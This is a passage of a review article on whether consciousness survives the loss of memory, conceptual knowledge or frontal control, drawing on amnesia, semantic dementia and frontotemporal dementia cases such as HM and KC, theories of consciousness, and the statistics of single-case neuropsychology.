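# Consciousness after severe cognitive loss: evidence from frontotemporal dementia, semantic dementia and amnesia

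## Consciousness, cognition and three kinds of brain disease

Some brain diseases take away a major mental capacity and leave the person conscious. P01, a young man, was working on a PhD when a three-day flu-like illness ended in seizures and intensive care. Scans showed abnormal signal in both hippocampi, the structures in the temporal lobes on which new memories depend, and his doctors diagnosed limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Twenty-seven months later he had given up the degree because his memory had not recovered. Yet his verbal IQ was 116, in the high average range. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, which reports his case, also describes his language, perception and executive function (planning, inhibition and other control of thought and action) as within normal limits.

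Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient loses one capacity but keeps another. Dissociations matter to the study of consciousness because most theories tie consciousness to some capacity, and a person who has lost that capacity but still has experiences casts doubt on the link. Researchers have used this method for decades. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, trace much of today's research on consciousness to patients whom psychologists studied from the 1950s to the 1970s, including people with amnesia who responded appropriately to things they denied having seen before.

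Most of the evidence comes from three conditions. Amnesic syndromes remove memory for events, semantic dementia removes knowledge of what things are, and the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) changes conduct, emotion and self-control.

### What consciousness is, and what it is not

Consciousness, or what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, means having experience of any kind, so that there is something it is like to be the person at that moment. Tasting coffee, having a toothache and feeling vaguely uneasy are all examples. A muddled or mistaken experience is still an experience, so patients can badly misunderstand the world and still be conscious.

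Wakefulness is different from experience. People who dream have experiences while asleep, and patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of experiencing anything. *The Current of Consciousness* (Friedman, Turk and Budson, 2023) likens wakefulness to a volume dial on which experience depends, but dreams fit this comparison rather badly. Responsiveness is also an unreliable guide to experience. The paper cites an intensive-care study in which about 15% of patients who gave no outward response to spoken commands showed a response in the electrical activity of the brain.

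Access is the availability of information for report, reasoning and control of action. In *Consciousness as a Memory System*, Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022) discuss an example William James quoted in 1890, in which someone deep in work does not hear the clock strike, notices just after it has stopped, and can then count the strokes. One reading is that the person experienced the strokes all along and gained access to them only afterwards. Budson and colleagues associate this reading with the philosopher Ned Block, who made the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness famous, but they prefer a different explanation. The example alone cannot settle which is right, because the only evidence about the earlier moment is what the person says later.

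Self-awareness, in its reflective form, is awareness of oneself as the one having the experience. A pianist absorbed in a piece may hear every note yet have no such awareness for minutes. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) note in *Consciousness science* that few people doubt that dogs have perceptual experiences, but that there is no convincing evidence that dogs reflect on themselves. The article also points out that the boundary between experience and self-awareness is not sharp, because moods and the feeling of owning one's body are experiences of being a self and seem to need no reflection.

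Consciousness is also not the same as intelligence. A man with a high fever may fail at a sum he would normally do in his head, yet feel his headache more intensely.

Whether a person is conscious at all is also a different question from what the person experiences at a given moment (the contents of consciousness), though researchers still argue about how cleanly the two can be separated. Budson and colleagues describe a driver so wrapped up in his thoughts that he ends up in the car park at work when he had meant to go to the post office. He was conscious the whole time, even though we might naturally say he wasn't conscious of where he was going. He mostly experienced his train of thought, not the road. Similarly, a disease could drastically change what someone experiences without bringing that person any closer to having no experience.

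### The three conditions

In an amnesic syndrome, memory fails severely while other intellectual abilities largely survive. The damage is usually in the hippocampus or more widely in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe. In Korsakoff's syndrome, a consequence of heavy drinking, it centres instead on the thalamus and nearby structures deep in the brain. Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, lists head injury, surgery for severe epilepsy, lack of oxygen, interrupted blood supply and infection with the herpes simplex virus as other causes. Amnesia impairs episodic memory, the memory for events one has lived through. Patients struggle to form new memories (anterograde amnesia) and usually lose some from before the injury (retrograde amnesia), especially the most recent ones. Many retain almost nothing after little more than half a minute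 of distraction. Language, movement, practical skills and much of the person's earlier factual knowledge survive. Working memory, the holding and using of a small amount of information over seconds, also survives on most tests, though researchers disagree about the harder ones. Most of these causes do their damage once and then stop. The amnesia is long-lasting or permanent but usually stable, so researchers can study the same patient for years.

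Semantic dementia progressively erodes conceptual knowledge, the knowledge of what things, words and people are. Clinicians also call it semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, because it tends to affect language first. The degeneration starts at the front of the temporal lobes, usually more on the left. In most cases the cause is an abnormal form of a protein called TDP-43, and *Semantic dementia*, a clinical overview, describes misfolded protein spreading through connected regions of the brain. Patients first lose the ability to name things. In *Memory consolidation and the hippocampus*, Nestor, Graham and colleagues (2002) tested JH, a 58-year-old woman who had had difficulty finding and understanding words for three years. She named 11 of 64 pictures, where healthy people name more than 62. She also did poorly when she had to choose which of two pictures went with a third, a task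 that needs no spoken answer, so word-finding was not her only problem. But she copied a complicated line drawing normally, and half an hour later she drew it from memory about as well as healthy people do.

As the disease advances, patients forget the differences between related things. Later they may be unable to recognise voices, identify objects by touch or know what a tool is for. In roughly 30% of cases the disease affects the right temporal lobe first, and the early signs are trouble recognising people and changes in social behaviour. The average age at diagnosis is 64. Progression is slow for a disease of this type, and half of patients survive for almost 13 years.

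The first symptoms of bvFTD are often changes in behaviour and emotion rather than intellectual decline. *Neurodegenerative disorders of the human frontal lobes* (2019) describes patients who lose their social decorum or empathy, or who develop new obsessions. Apathy, impulsiveness and a changed appetite are also common. The degeneration affects the prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of the frontal areas that control movement, and the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. Within the frontal lobes it mainly affects the underside and inner surface, according to Nestor and colleagues. Planning and mental flexibility also suffer, but some patients still do well on tests that depend on the outer surface of the frontal lobes, such as remembering locations for a few seconds. A diagnosis of bvFTD therefore does not prove that all executive functions are impaired.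 The underlying protein is harder to predict than in semantic dementia. It is TDP-43 in many patients, tau in others, and occasionally FUS. Head injuries, strokes and operations can damage the same parts of the brain, but unlike the dementia, this damage does not keep spreading.

### One family, and its blurred edges

Semantic dementia and bvFTD both belong to frontotemporal dementia, a family of diseases that damage the frontal and temporal lobes. About half of cases take the behavioural form, according to *The neural bases of frontotemporal dementia and primary progressive aphasia subtypes*, and the rest begin with language problems. *The Role of Tau beyond Alzheimer's Disease* estimates that frontotemporal dementia lasts around 8 to 10 years. Late in the illness, patients may also develop stiffness, slowness or muscle weakness.

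Semantic dementia and bvFTD are less distinct in patients than in textbooks. Murley, Coyle-Gilchrist and colleagues (2020), in *Redefining the multidimensional clinical phenotypes of frontotemporal lobar degeneration syndromes*, tried to find everyone with one of these syndromes in two English counties, and examined 310 people. They set aside the rules that make the diagnoses mutually exclusive and checked each patient against every set of criteria. Sixty-two per cent met the criteria for more than one syndrome. Much of that overlap involved two related movement disorders that the study also covered, so the figure probably overstates the overlap between semantic dementia and bvFTD. Thirty-eight patients met the criteria for both, but only 25 of the people examined had semantic dementia as their main diagnosis, so at least 13 of the 38 had a different main diagnosis.

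The overlap also grows over time. Murley and colleagues saw 46 of their patients again after an average of 3.6 years, and the number who met two or more sets of criteria had risen from 33 to 42. These patients had been younger than the others at the start and had survived to be seen again, so the figures may not hold for all patients. They do agree with Nestor and colleagues' clinical report that all patients eventually show both frontal and temporal involvement. A patient seen early may have lost little more than one capacity, but some years later the same patient has probably lost several, which makes it much harder to tell which loss is responsible for what.

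### Five theories

There are many theories of consciousness, and researchers disagree even about what needs explaining. Five of the theories make claims that evidence from these diseases can challenge to some degree.

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many otherwise separate systems, so that the person can report it, remember it and act on it. On this view, consciousness depends on attention and access. In Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Stanislas Dehaene sets out the theory and places the workspace in a network of long-distance neurons that includes both prefrontal and parietal cortex. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state such as seeing red is conscious only if the brain also has a second state representing that it is in the first. They require a kind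 of self-monitoring that is related to metacognition (judging one's own mental states) but is automatic and unconscious in many versions. Many higher-order theorists look for it in the prefrontal cortex.

Other theorists place consciousness further back in the brain. Recurrent processing theory, which Victor Lamme developed mainly from work on vision, holds that experience arises when higher and lower sensory areas send signals back and forth, and that a single forward sweep of activity is never enough. In Lamme's view, sensory cortex can do this on its own, and the frontal lobes add attention, working memory and the ability to report. Integrated information theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within a physical system. It measures consciousness by a quantity, Φ (phi), that reflects how far the system forms a whole that cannot be reduced to its parts. The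 theory does not require any cognitive capacity for consciousness, and its proponents expect the tissue that supports consciousness to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

Budson and colleagues' memory theory holds that consciousness first developed as part of episodic memory, and that what people take for direct experience of the present is a memory of unconscious processing a moment earlier. It gives the central role to sensory, working, semantic and episodic memory together, and to the whole cerebral cortex.

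Some of these positions are compatible. Boston University's *Researchers Explain the Neural Mechanisms That Enable Conscious Experience* (2026) presents a newer version of the memory theory as a complement to the workspace account. This version emphasizes three large brain networks, one of them frontoparietal.

Experiments have not settled which theory of consciousness is right. Cleeremans and colleagues report a database of 511 experiments, in which researchers interpreted 239 results as supporting global workspace theory and 56 as challenging it; for higher-order theories, the figures are 14 and 9. These totals reflect what researchers set out to find as much as they reflect the brain, because most of the experiments were attempts to support a theory and few compared theories. In one large study that did, the Cogitate Consortium tested global workspace theory against integrated information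 theory in 256 people. Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026) report in *Consciousness in the Brain* that the results went against some predictions of each theory.

Patients provide a different kind of evidence because they have actually lost a capacity, and their conditions test some theories more than others. Amnesia bears most directly on the memory theory. Semantic dementia bears on it too, because the theory counts semantic memory as part of the system that produces consciousness. Frontal damage matters most to higher-order theories, and to workspace theory to the extent that the workspace depends on its prefrontal part. All three conditions are weaker tests of recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory, at least early on, when the damage is mostly outside the regions on which those theories rely.

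## What the loss of a capacity can show about consciousness

A man with severe amnesia tells his doctor that his knee hurts. In a few minutes he will have forgotten the conversation, but he seems to feel the pain now, which suggests that feeling pain does not require the kind of memory he has lost. Most arguments from brain disease to theories of consciousness have this form. If C stands for the capacity in question, the steps are:

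1. The patient has lost C.
2. The patient is conscious.
3. Nothing else in the patient does C's work.
4. So consciousness does not require C.

The argument needs the third step because someone who thinks that consciousness depends on memory usually means that it depends on something memory does, such as linking one moment to the next. A patient who is conscious without C is a counterexample to the literal claim that consciousness requires C, but not to what the theorist meant if another process now does this.

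### Has the patient really lost the capacity?

Neuropsychologists usually establish a loss by comparing a patient's test score with those of healthy people of similar age. They often study patients one at a time, because two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different damage. An average of their scores may describe neither, as Davies points out in *Double Dissociation*, a paper on how such studies support theories of the mind.

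The healthy comparison group is often small, so it gives only a rough idea of how healthy people in general would score. A test that Crawford and Howell popularised in neuropsychology in 1998 allows for this:

t = (patient's score − control mean) / (control SD × √((n + 1)/n))

The controls are the healthy people, n is the number of controls, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary. The square root makes the test stricter when the group is small and approaches 1 as the group grows. The researcher then looks up t in the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which also allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation.

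Suppose that ten healthy people score an average of 50 out of 60 on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 6, and that a patient scores 35. Then t is −15 / (6 × √(11/10)), or −2.38, which with nine degrees of freedom gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.02. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for these comparisons, explain that this p-value also estimates the proportion of healthy people who would score lower than the patient, here about 2%. A researcher who treated the ten people's mean and standard deviation as exact would put the figure at 0.6%, making the patient look three times as unusual. Some other versions of the t-test do even worse than that shortcut. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five that researchers had used with single patients and found three unfit for the purpose because they produced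 far too many false alarms.

Even a sound statistical test can leave a lot of uncertainty. Rittmo and McIntosh analyse the scores of DF, a patient with damage to visual areas of the brain, and 28 healthy people. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one usually feels heavier, and researchers expected DF to be less prone to this illusion when she judged size by sight. From her score (t = −1.72), they estimated that 4.8% of healthy people would show a weaker illusion than she did, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%.

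Testing more healthy people would give a better estimate of how much they vary, but it wouldn't reduce that variation, so a patient with a real but moderate loss could still score within the normal range. This matters for dissociations, which require one capacity to be impaired and another to be normal. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, found by simulation that the conventional criteria, a low score on one task and a normal score on another, often identified dissociations in healthy people. The error rate was low when they also required the gap between the two scores to be unusual. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend using several tasks for each capacity and testing the patient more than once.

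A test can show a convincing deficit in a capacity without showing that the capacity is entirely gone. The patient in the invented example still got 35 points out of 60. A score of zero would be stronger evidence of a total loss, but it might only mean that every question was too hard for what remained of the capacity. Davies recounts Karl Lashley's finding that damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex, wherever it was, seriously disturbed its running of a complex maze, but damage to as much as half of the cortex had no effect on a simpler one. Consciousness might likewise need only a little of a capacity on which a clinical test makes heavy demands, in which case a patient could fail the test completely and still have enough of the capacity to be conscious.

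Researchers comparing two cognitive capacities can partly deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient does well on task A and badly on task B while another shows the reverse. The standard example involves two patients known as HM and KF. HM, whose surgeon had removed parts of both medial temporal lobes, could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could repeat six digits in order and five backwards. KF had a severe head injury that damaged the left parietal lobe. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. KF's case makes it very hard to maintain the explanation that HM's case alone might suggest, that long-term memory is simply the harder job for a single memory system.

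Davies argues that a double dissociation supports the best explanation of the evidence but does not prove it. For example, if two tasks use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees, partial damage to one component or the other could also produce a double dissociation.

It is hard to see how anyone could show a double dissociation between consciousness as a whole and another capacity, such as memory. That would require a patient with normal memory and no experience, who could not be given a memory test in the ordinary way. Arguments about consciousness therefore usually rest on a dissociation in one direction, in which a patient loses the other capacity but remains conscious. This leaves open the possibility that being conscious is just the less demanding task.

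Arguments about consciousness based on the loss of a capacity avoid some of the difficulties that neuropsychologists face. *Lesions and Persons*, the abstract of a talk that draws on a book about episodic amnesia, describes research that starts from what a person has lost and asks how far that person can still understand time, reflect on moral questions or maintain a sense of self. This research uses dissociation without trying to divide the mind into components or find them in the brain. Similarly, an argument about consciousness based on memory loss requires that the patient really lacks memory, but it does not depend on where memory is in the brain or whether it is a separate component.

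### Is the patient conscious?

Nobody can observe another person's experience directly. Researchers and doctors infer it mainly from what people report, how flexibly they respond and what emotions they show.

Laboratory studies of consciousness usually rely on reports. Experimenters ask people whether they saw something, how clearly they saw it or how confident they are, or invite them to bet on their answers. Michel and Morales (2019), in *Minority reports*, explain that to report an experience, a person must also retain information about what they saw, access it, often judge its quality, and plan a response. A disease that disrupts any of these steps could prevent the report without preventing the experience. So a clear and fitting report is good evidence that someone is conscious, but a missing report is much weaker evidence that they are not.

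Akinetic mutism, an extreme example, can follow damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Patients follow an examiner with their eyes but do not respond to commands. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back?*, note that those who recover typically say they were conscious but had no motivation to respond. They also cite research suggesting that people are conscious in about 20% of cases in which anaesthesia leaves them unresponsive and cut off from their surroundings.

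Flexible behaviour is useful evidence of consciousness when patients can't describe what they feel. A patient might squint at the window, move her chair and, when that doesn't help, close the blind. No simple reflex could deal with discomfort in this way. But such behaviour doesn't prove that she is conscious. LeDoux and colleagues describe nineteenth-century studies in which animals without a cerebral cortex still behaved quite flexibly, and researchers disagreed about whether the animals felt anything.

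Emotional expression can also mislead. The neurologist David Ferrier warned that a rabbit's cry when its foot is pinched might be only a reflex, and some neurological patients burst into tears or laughter without feeling sad or amused. Emotional expression is better evidence of consciousness when it fits the situation and what the person is saying, as when a patient brightens at a daughter's arrival and asks her to stay. A blank face is poor evidence that someone is not conscious, particularly in bvFTD, which can blunt emotion in people who are plainly awake and talking.

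Words, actions and emotions that fit the situation are not decisive evidence of consciousness, even in healthy people. But when a patient shows all three, we would need a special reason to doubt that the patient is conscious, and the loss of memory or word meaning is not obviously such a reason.

Brain damage can make people's reports unreliable on particular subjects without giving much reason to doubt what they say about others. Patients with amnesia cannot say what happened this morning, patients with semantic dementia lack the words for many things, and patients with bvFTD often misjudge how much they have changed. But if a man wrongly insists that he still goes to work every day, that is not much reason to doubt him when he says that his soup is too hot, especially if he is also blowing on it to cool it.

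The objection is stronger when a patient makes a more ambitious claim, such as that her experience is just as rich as it was before her illness. To know this, she would have to remember what her experience used to be like, have the concepts to compare it with her experience now, and judge any difference accurately. Her testimony is therefore rather poor evidence that her consciousness has not changed, though it is good evidence that she is conscious.

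People who have forgotten an experience may wrongly conclude that they never had it. For example, doctors often give the sedative midazolam before passing a camera into a patient's gut. At moderate doses, patients can stay awake enough to answer questions, follow instructions and complain if something hurts, but they may remember none of it because the drug interferes with forming new memories. If a man groaned and asked the doctor to stop, it would be odd to say he had felt nothing merely because he could not remember it an hour later.

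Sedatives dull consciousness as well as memory, and under deep sedation a patient may have no experience at all. A patient who was conscious but formed no memories may afterwards recall just as little as one who had no experience, so what the patient said and did at the time is much better evidence of consciousness than later recall. Likewise, if a patient with amnesia doesn't remember being in pain a few hours earlier, we can conclude very little about whether they were.

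### Blindsight

In people with blindsight, performance on visual tasks conflicts with reports of what they see. The condition follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the main area through which signals from the eyes reach the rest of the cortex. Patients say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field, but some do much better than chance when experimenters ask them to guess where something is or which way it is moving. The usual interpretation is that visual information guides their answers without causing any visual experience.

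Blindsight is the reverse of the amnesia case, in which the man with the sore knee has an experience but lacks a capacity. A person with blindsight can still discriminate some visual stimuli but seems to lack the experience that normally goes with doing so. If the usual interpretation is right, people can discriminate a visual stimulus without experiencing it, so a good score on one task does not prove that the person was aware of the stimuli in it. This does not mean the person is unconscious, since people with blindsight hear, feel and think as others do, and most see normally in the rest of their visual field.

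LeDoux and colleagues group blindsight with amnesia, but patients deny different things in the two conditions. Patients with amnesia deny having seen a picture *before*, and they may be looking at it and enjoying it as they say so.

Some critics doubt that blindsight is unconscious at all. *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, an exchange between the philosophers Ian Phillips and Ned Block, sets out the difficulty in terms of signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say that they detected it. The first quantity is sensitivity, d′, and the second is the response criterion, c. They can be calculated from the rate of hits (saying "yes" when the stimulus is there) and the rate of false alarms (saying "yes" when it is not):

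d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a faint light appears on half of the trials in an experiment. Anna says "yes" on 84% of the trials with the light and 16% of those without it. Ben is more cautious and says "yes" on 16% of the trials with the light and about 0.1% of those without it. Anna's d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and Ben's is −1 − (−3) = 2, so they are equally sensitive. Their criteria are 0 and 2. If the experimenter now shows two displays in turn and asks which one contained the light, caution no longer matters, and the theory predicts that both will be right about 92% of the time. Ben would look much like someone with blindsight, because he denied seeing the light on 84% of the trials when it was there but can nearly always pick it out.

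Researchers still disagree about whether blindsight is vision without awareness, as it is usually interpreted. Critics think people with blindsight have a very faint or strange form of conscious vision that they hesitate to call seeing. Defenders of the usual interpretation accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but they point to cases in which awareness is much poorer than performance would suggest. They add that a change in a patient's criterion for reporting a stimulus may reflect a change in experience, not just caution.

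Blindsight may show that some visual processing can happen without awareness, but it doesn't show that everything we normally call seeing can. *Debate on Unconscious Perception* cites a blindsight patient, DB, who matched colours purely by wavelength. DB lacked colour constancy, which makes a white shirt look white both in daylight and under a yellow lamp.

### Does something else do the work?

If a patient has lost the capacity and is conscious, another process may be compensating for the loss. Neuropsychologists usually assume that damage can remove parts of the mind's normal organisation but cannot add new ones. Davies points out that this assumption still allows patients to recover a skill by using their intact abilities in a new way. Such compensation is a problem for the argument about consciousness, because if the intact abilities now do whatever the lost one did for consciousness,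 the patient does not show that consciousness is possible without that function.

The speed of a loss affects whether the brain has time to reorganise. Semantic dementia develops over years, so the patient has a long time to adjust, whereas encephalitis can destroy much of a person's memory within days or weeks. Midazolam impairs memory within minutes, much too fast for extensive reorganisation, yet people who have taken it still talk and complain. Reorganisation is therefore a poor explanation of why they remain conscious, though the drug does not remove all memory and it wears off.

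A brain may also have had a spare mechanism before the damage. Michel and Morales note that brains often have more than one way of carrying out the same function, so damage to one mechanism may not reveal the others. This is mainly a problem for arguments about brain regions. If a second region takes over the memory work of the first, the patient's memory should be better than the scan would suggest, and a memory test has a good chance of detecting this. It is harder to rule out that a different capacity now supports consciousness in place of the lost one. This possibility matters most for patients who have lost several capacities together.

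Nobody can prove that nothing else performs the lost capacity's function, and it would be unreasonable to demand such proof. But someone who defends a theory by appealing to a substitute ought to say what the substitute is and how we could tell if it were missing, because otherwise no patient could count against the theory.

Another objection is that someone who loses a capacity at fifty has used it for decades and may keep much of what they developed through it. People who become deaf as adults can usually still speak, but this doesn't show that hearing played no part in how they learned to speak. Similarly, years of remembering may have given a person concepts, habits and a settled sense of self that survive when the remembering stops. Cases of adult loss can therefore show that a person can remain conscious without C, but not that they could have become conscious without ever having it.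 People who never developed episodic memory are better evidence on that point.

How much these cases count against a theory depends on what the theory explains. A theory of how consciousness develops in childhood could be compatible with every case of adult amnesia. A theory of what makes an experience conscious at the moment it happens is harder to reconcile with them, because it requires the relevant process to be running at that moment.

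### The ways a capacity can matter

Even if consciousness does not require a capacity, the capacity may still matter to it. It is useful to distinguish four roles.

A capacity is necessary if a person without it would have no experience. It is contributing if it helps to produce consciousness but a person can be conscious without it. This is roughly how each eye contributes to sight, since someone who loses an eye can still see, but with a narrower view and poorer depth perception. A capacity shapes only the contents of consciousness if losing it changes what a person experiences but not whether they are conscious. For instance, damage to part of the occipital cortex can take away colour vision, but the person still sees in shades of grey. A background condition supports or modulates consciousness without being part of what produces a particular experience. Boly and colleagues give the supply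 of blood and oxygen to the cortex as examples, and also include the influence of attention and working memory.

These roles can overlap. Blood flow is a background condition, but it is also necessary, because a person whose brain has no blood flow soon has no experience. It is also debatable how sharp the line is between background conditions and the rest. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, compare the case to lighting a match, which takes oxygen as well as striking. We tend to treat the oxygen as background because it is nearly always there, but it contributes no less to the fire.

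Klein and colleagues think that much of the science of consciousness has pursued the wrong goal. The official goal is to find the neural correlates of consciousness, usually defined as the smallest set of brain processes sufficient for an experience. But a typical experiment compares the brain of someone who sees a face with the brain of someone who sees a house, which leaves out anything the brain needs for both experiences. It may identify an area that responds to faces, but nobody expects tissue from that area to experience a face when isolated from the rest of the brain.

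They propose that researchers look for difference makers instead. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward and others, who explain causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second when everything else relevant is held fixed. So a pattern of brain activity is a difference maker for an experience if some intervention on that activity would change the experience. A capacity such as memory can pass the same test without being necessary or sufficient for the experience.

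A difference maker makes a difference between particular alternatives. In an example from Klein and colleagues, influenza may explain why someone has a fever rather than no fever, while the person's immune system may explain why the fever is severe rather than mild. Similarly, damage to the hippocampus could explain why a woman knows about her wedding only from photographs, rather than remembering living through it, without affecting whether she is conscious. The question of whether memory matters to consciousness is therefore too vague to have a single answer.

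One clear case of a patient who remains conscious after losing a capacity is enough to show that consciousness does not require it, but the capacity may still contribute to consciousness. Without it, the patient might be conscious less reliably, or have experiences that are thinner or less connected than they would have been with the capacity intact. To test this, researchers would need to compare patients with healthy people in detail, or the same patient before and after the loss, and patients' own testimony is least reliable for such comparisons.

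A capacity's contribution to consciousness may appear only in certain circumstances. Klein and colleagues imagine a feeling of suffocating paranoia that arises only when someone is under the influence of marijuana and believes that the police are at the door. A researcher who studied only sober people would wrongly conclude that the belief had nothing to do with the feeling. Similarly, a capacity could matter a great deal when a person is drowsy, feverish or overwhelmed, but make no visible difference in a quiet clinic.

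Disease is also an imprecise intervention. An ideal one would change a single thing and affect experience only through that change, but encephalitis or a degenerating temporal lobe damages several things together. Klein and colleagues compare this to the problem economists face when they want to know what a higher minimum wage would do by itself but can study only real policies, adopted in changing economies. The problem is serious for anyone trying to show that a capacity contributes to consciousness, because other damage may be responsible for a change in a patient's experience. It matters much less for the argument against necessity, because if a patient has lost C and several other things and is still conscious, the additional losses do not weaken the case that consciousness can exist without C.

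## Episodic memory and awareness of a personal past

Remembering an event and knowing a fact are different experiences. A man may know that he broke his arm as a child only because his mother told him. If he remembers breaking it, he seems to relive part of the event, such as the fall and the cold ground. The psychologist Endel Tulving built a theory of memory and consciousness on this difference. The cases of HM and KC, two men with severe amnesia, show most clearly what a person is like when the experience of remembering events is nearly or entirely gone.

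### Tulving's three kinds of awareness

In *Memory and Consciousness* (1985), Tulving distinguished three kinds of awareness and paired each with a kind of memory. Anoetic ("not knowing") awareness is tacit awareness of oneself and one's surroundings in the present, and goes with procedural memory, the memory for skills and habits. Noetic ("knowing") awareness is awareness of facts and concepts, and goes with semantic memory. Autonoetic ("self-knowing") awareness is the sense of re-experiencing one's past or pre-experiencing one's future, and goes with episodic memory.

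A cyclist who feels the bicycle tilt and corrects it without thinking has anoetic awareness. If she reflects that she learned to ride when she was six, her awareness is noetic, because she is thinking of a fact, even though it is about herself. If she recalls the moment when her father let go of the saddle, her awareness is autonoetic.

On this theory, a person with no episodic memory would lose autonoetic awareness but keep the other two kinds. He would know that he got married but be unable to relive the wedding. He would also be unable to imagine himself at breakfast tomorrow, because, according to Tulving, imagining one's future also requires autonoetic awareness. The theory does not predict that he would stop feeling pain, such as a toothache. Tulving described one such patient as conscious in some ways but not in others, meaning that the man had some of the three kinds of awareness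 but lacked another.

Researchers use "anoetic" in two ways. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* treats anoetic awareness as a real, if tacit, kind of experience. Postle (2009), in *The Hippocampus, Memory, and Consciousness*, uses the word when past learning affects what people do without their knowing it, and suggests that "anoetic performance" might be a better term. Anoetic awareness and anoetic performance both survive in amnesia, but only anoetic awareness is evidence that a patient has experiences.

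### HM

HM had epilepsy that drugs could not control. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed much of the inner part of both his temporal lobes. *Medial temporal lobe structures are needed to re-experience remote autobiographical memories* (Steinvorth, Levine and Corkin, 2005) describes later scans of his brain. They showed that the operation had removed about the front half of each hippocampus, the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and most of each amygdala, a structure important to emotion. The back two centimetres of each hippocampus remained but had shrunk. The rest of his cortex looked largely normal for his age.

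HM's IQ was 106, slightly above the average of 100. On a memory scale with the same average he scored 72, and on its test of delayed recall he scored below 65. In another test, an examiner reads out the same 15 words five times and asks the person to recall them after each reading. HM recalled a total of 12 words out of a possible 75. Later he could recall none of them and recognised only four.

HM remembered facts much better if he had learned them before his operation. Postle reports that HM took a test nine times between 1974 and 2000 that asked him to identify famous people from photographs. He never identified more than 20% of the people who became famous after his operation. He always identified between 50% and 75% of those famous in the 1930s and 1940s, while healthy people his age averaged about 40%.

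He could also learn without knowing that he had learned. With practice he became better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember the earlier sessions. After reading a list of words, he was more likely to use them to complete three-letter beginnings, although five minutes later he seemed unaware that there had been a list. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, cite such results as a reason not to assume that memory, behaviour and experience always go together.

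Postle describes a game that HM played with two companions while researchers were driving him to or from the laboratory. Each player chose a colour and counted the oncoming cars painted in it. HM chose white, kept his own score, joined in an argument about whether a teal car counted as green or blue, and won by reaching 20 first. A few minutes after the game ended, one of his companions asked what he was thinking about, and he replied that his count of white cars was now 36.

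The conversation then moved on to the date, the president and a train journey from HM's youth. When the driver asked what game they had been playing, HM did not know. Telling him that they had been counting cars, or listing the three colours, did not help. He did not remember winning, though at the time he had chuckled and smiled with satisfaction.

HM's behaviour at the time is better evidence of his experience than what he could recall afterwards, as is also true of patients who have taken midazolam. He counted, argued and smiled, which strongly suggests that he was enjoying the game.

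HM also could no longer recall most events from his life before the operation. Steinvorth and colleagues asked him to describe one event from each of five periods of his life, spending at least half an hour on each period and prompting him with a list of about 100 typical events. He managed only one, a flight over his home town in a small plane when he was 15, which he described in as much detail as healthy people gave for their teenage memories. He offered only general scripts, such as taking a test at school, for his childhood and early adulthood. He also described an uncle's wedding, but gave his age as 7 on one occasion and 12 on another. He spoke fluently and in detail about public events from the same years, so he did not have a general difficulty with telling stories.

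Researchers disagree about how much of the distant past such patients lose. According to the standard theory of consolidation, old memories of all kinds eventually become independent of the hippocampus. According to multiple trace theory, only memories of facts do, and reliving an event always requires the hippocampus. HM's results support multiple trace theory. An earlier study of eight amnesic patients found no lack of detail in their old memories, but Steinvorth and colleagues object that its interviewers decided for themselves when to prompt and when a participant had nothing more to add.

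The dispute matters because a patient who can still relive his childhood has not lost autonoetic awareness, and HM's memory of his flight suggests that he had a little left. His case is excellent evidence that someone can be conscious while forming almost no new episodic memories, but it is less certain that he had no episodic memory at all.

His experience may have changed in ways that had little to do with memory. He was worse than other people at identifying pain, and he rated his hunger about the same before and after a meal. Researchers suspect that removing his amygdalae caused these deficits.

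### KC

KC (Kent Cochrane) comes closer to a complete loss of episodic memory. In October 1981, when he was 30, a motorcycle accident left him unconscious for three days. Tulving and colleagues (1988) examined him five years later and found that he could form almost no new memories and that his amnesia for personal events covered his whole life.

He died in 2014, and his family donated his brain to research. Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) report in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* that his right hippocampus was 91% smaller than the average for healthy people of his age, and his left hippocampus 83% smaller. The damage also extended to parts of the left frontal and occipital lobes, the thalamus and the underside of both frontal lobes, so it is risky to attribute everything unusual about him to the hippocampus.

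KC's IQ was average, and he performed normally on tests of working memory, abstract reasoning and switching between rules. He was slow to produce lists of words and had trouble with some colours and with faces in poor light. He could play chess and the piano and explain how to change a tyre. He could find his way round the neighbourhood where he had lived before the accident, but he could not recall the floor plan of a library where he had worked for five years.

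Researchers took KC to his former homes and schools and showed him family photographs. He could often name the people in a picture but could not say what had happened that day. He did no better than chance even when he only had to recognise details of events from his own life. He knew many facts about himself, including his date of birth, that he had visited New Orleans, and that his brother had died. In Tulving's terms, he knew his past noetically but had no autonoetic awareness of it.

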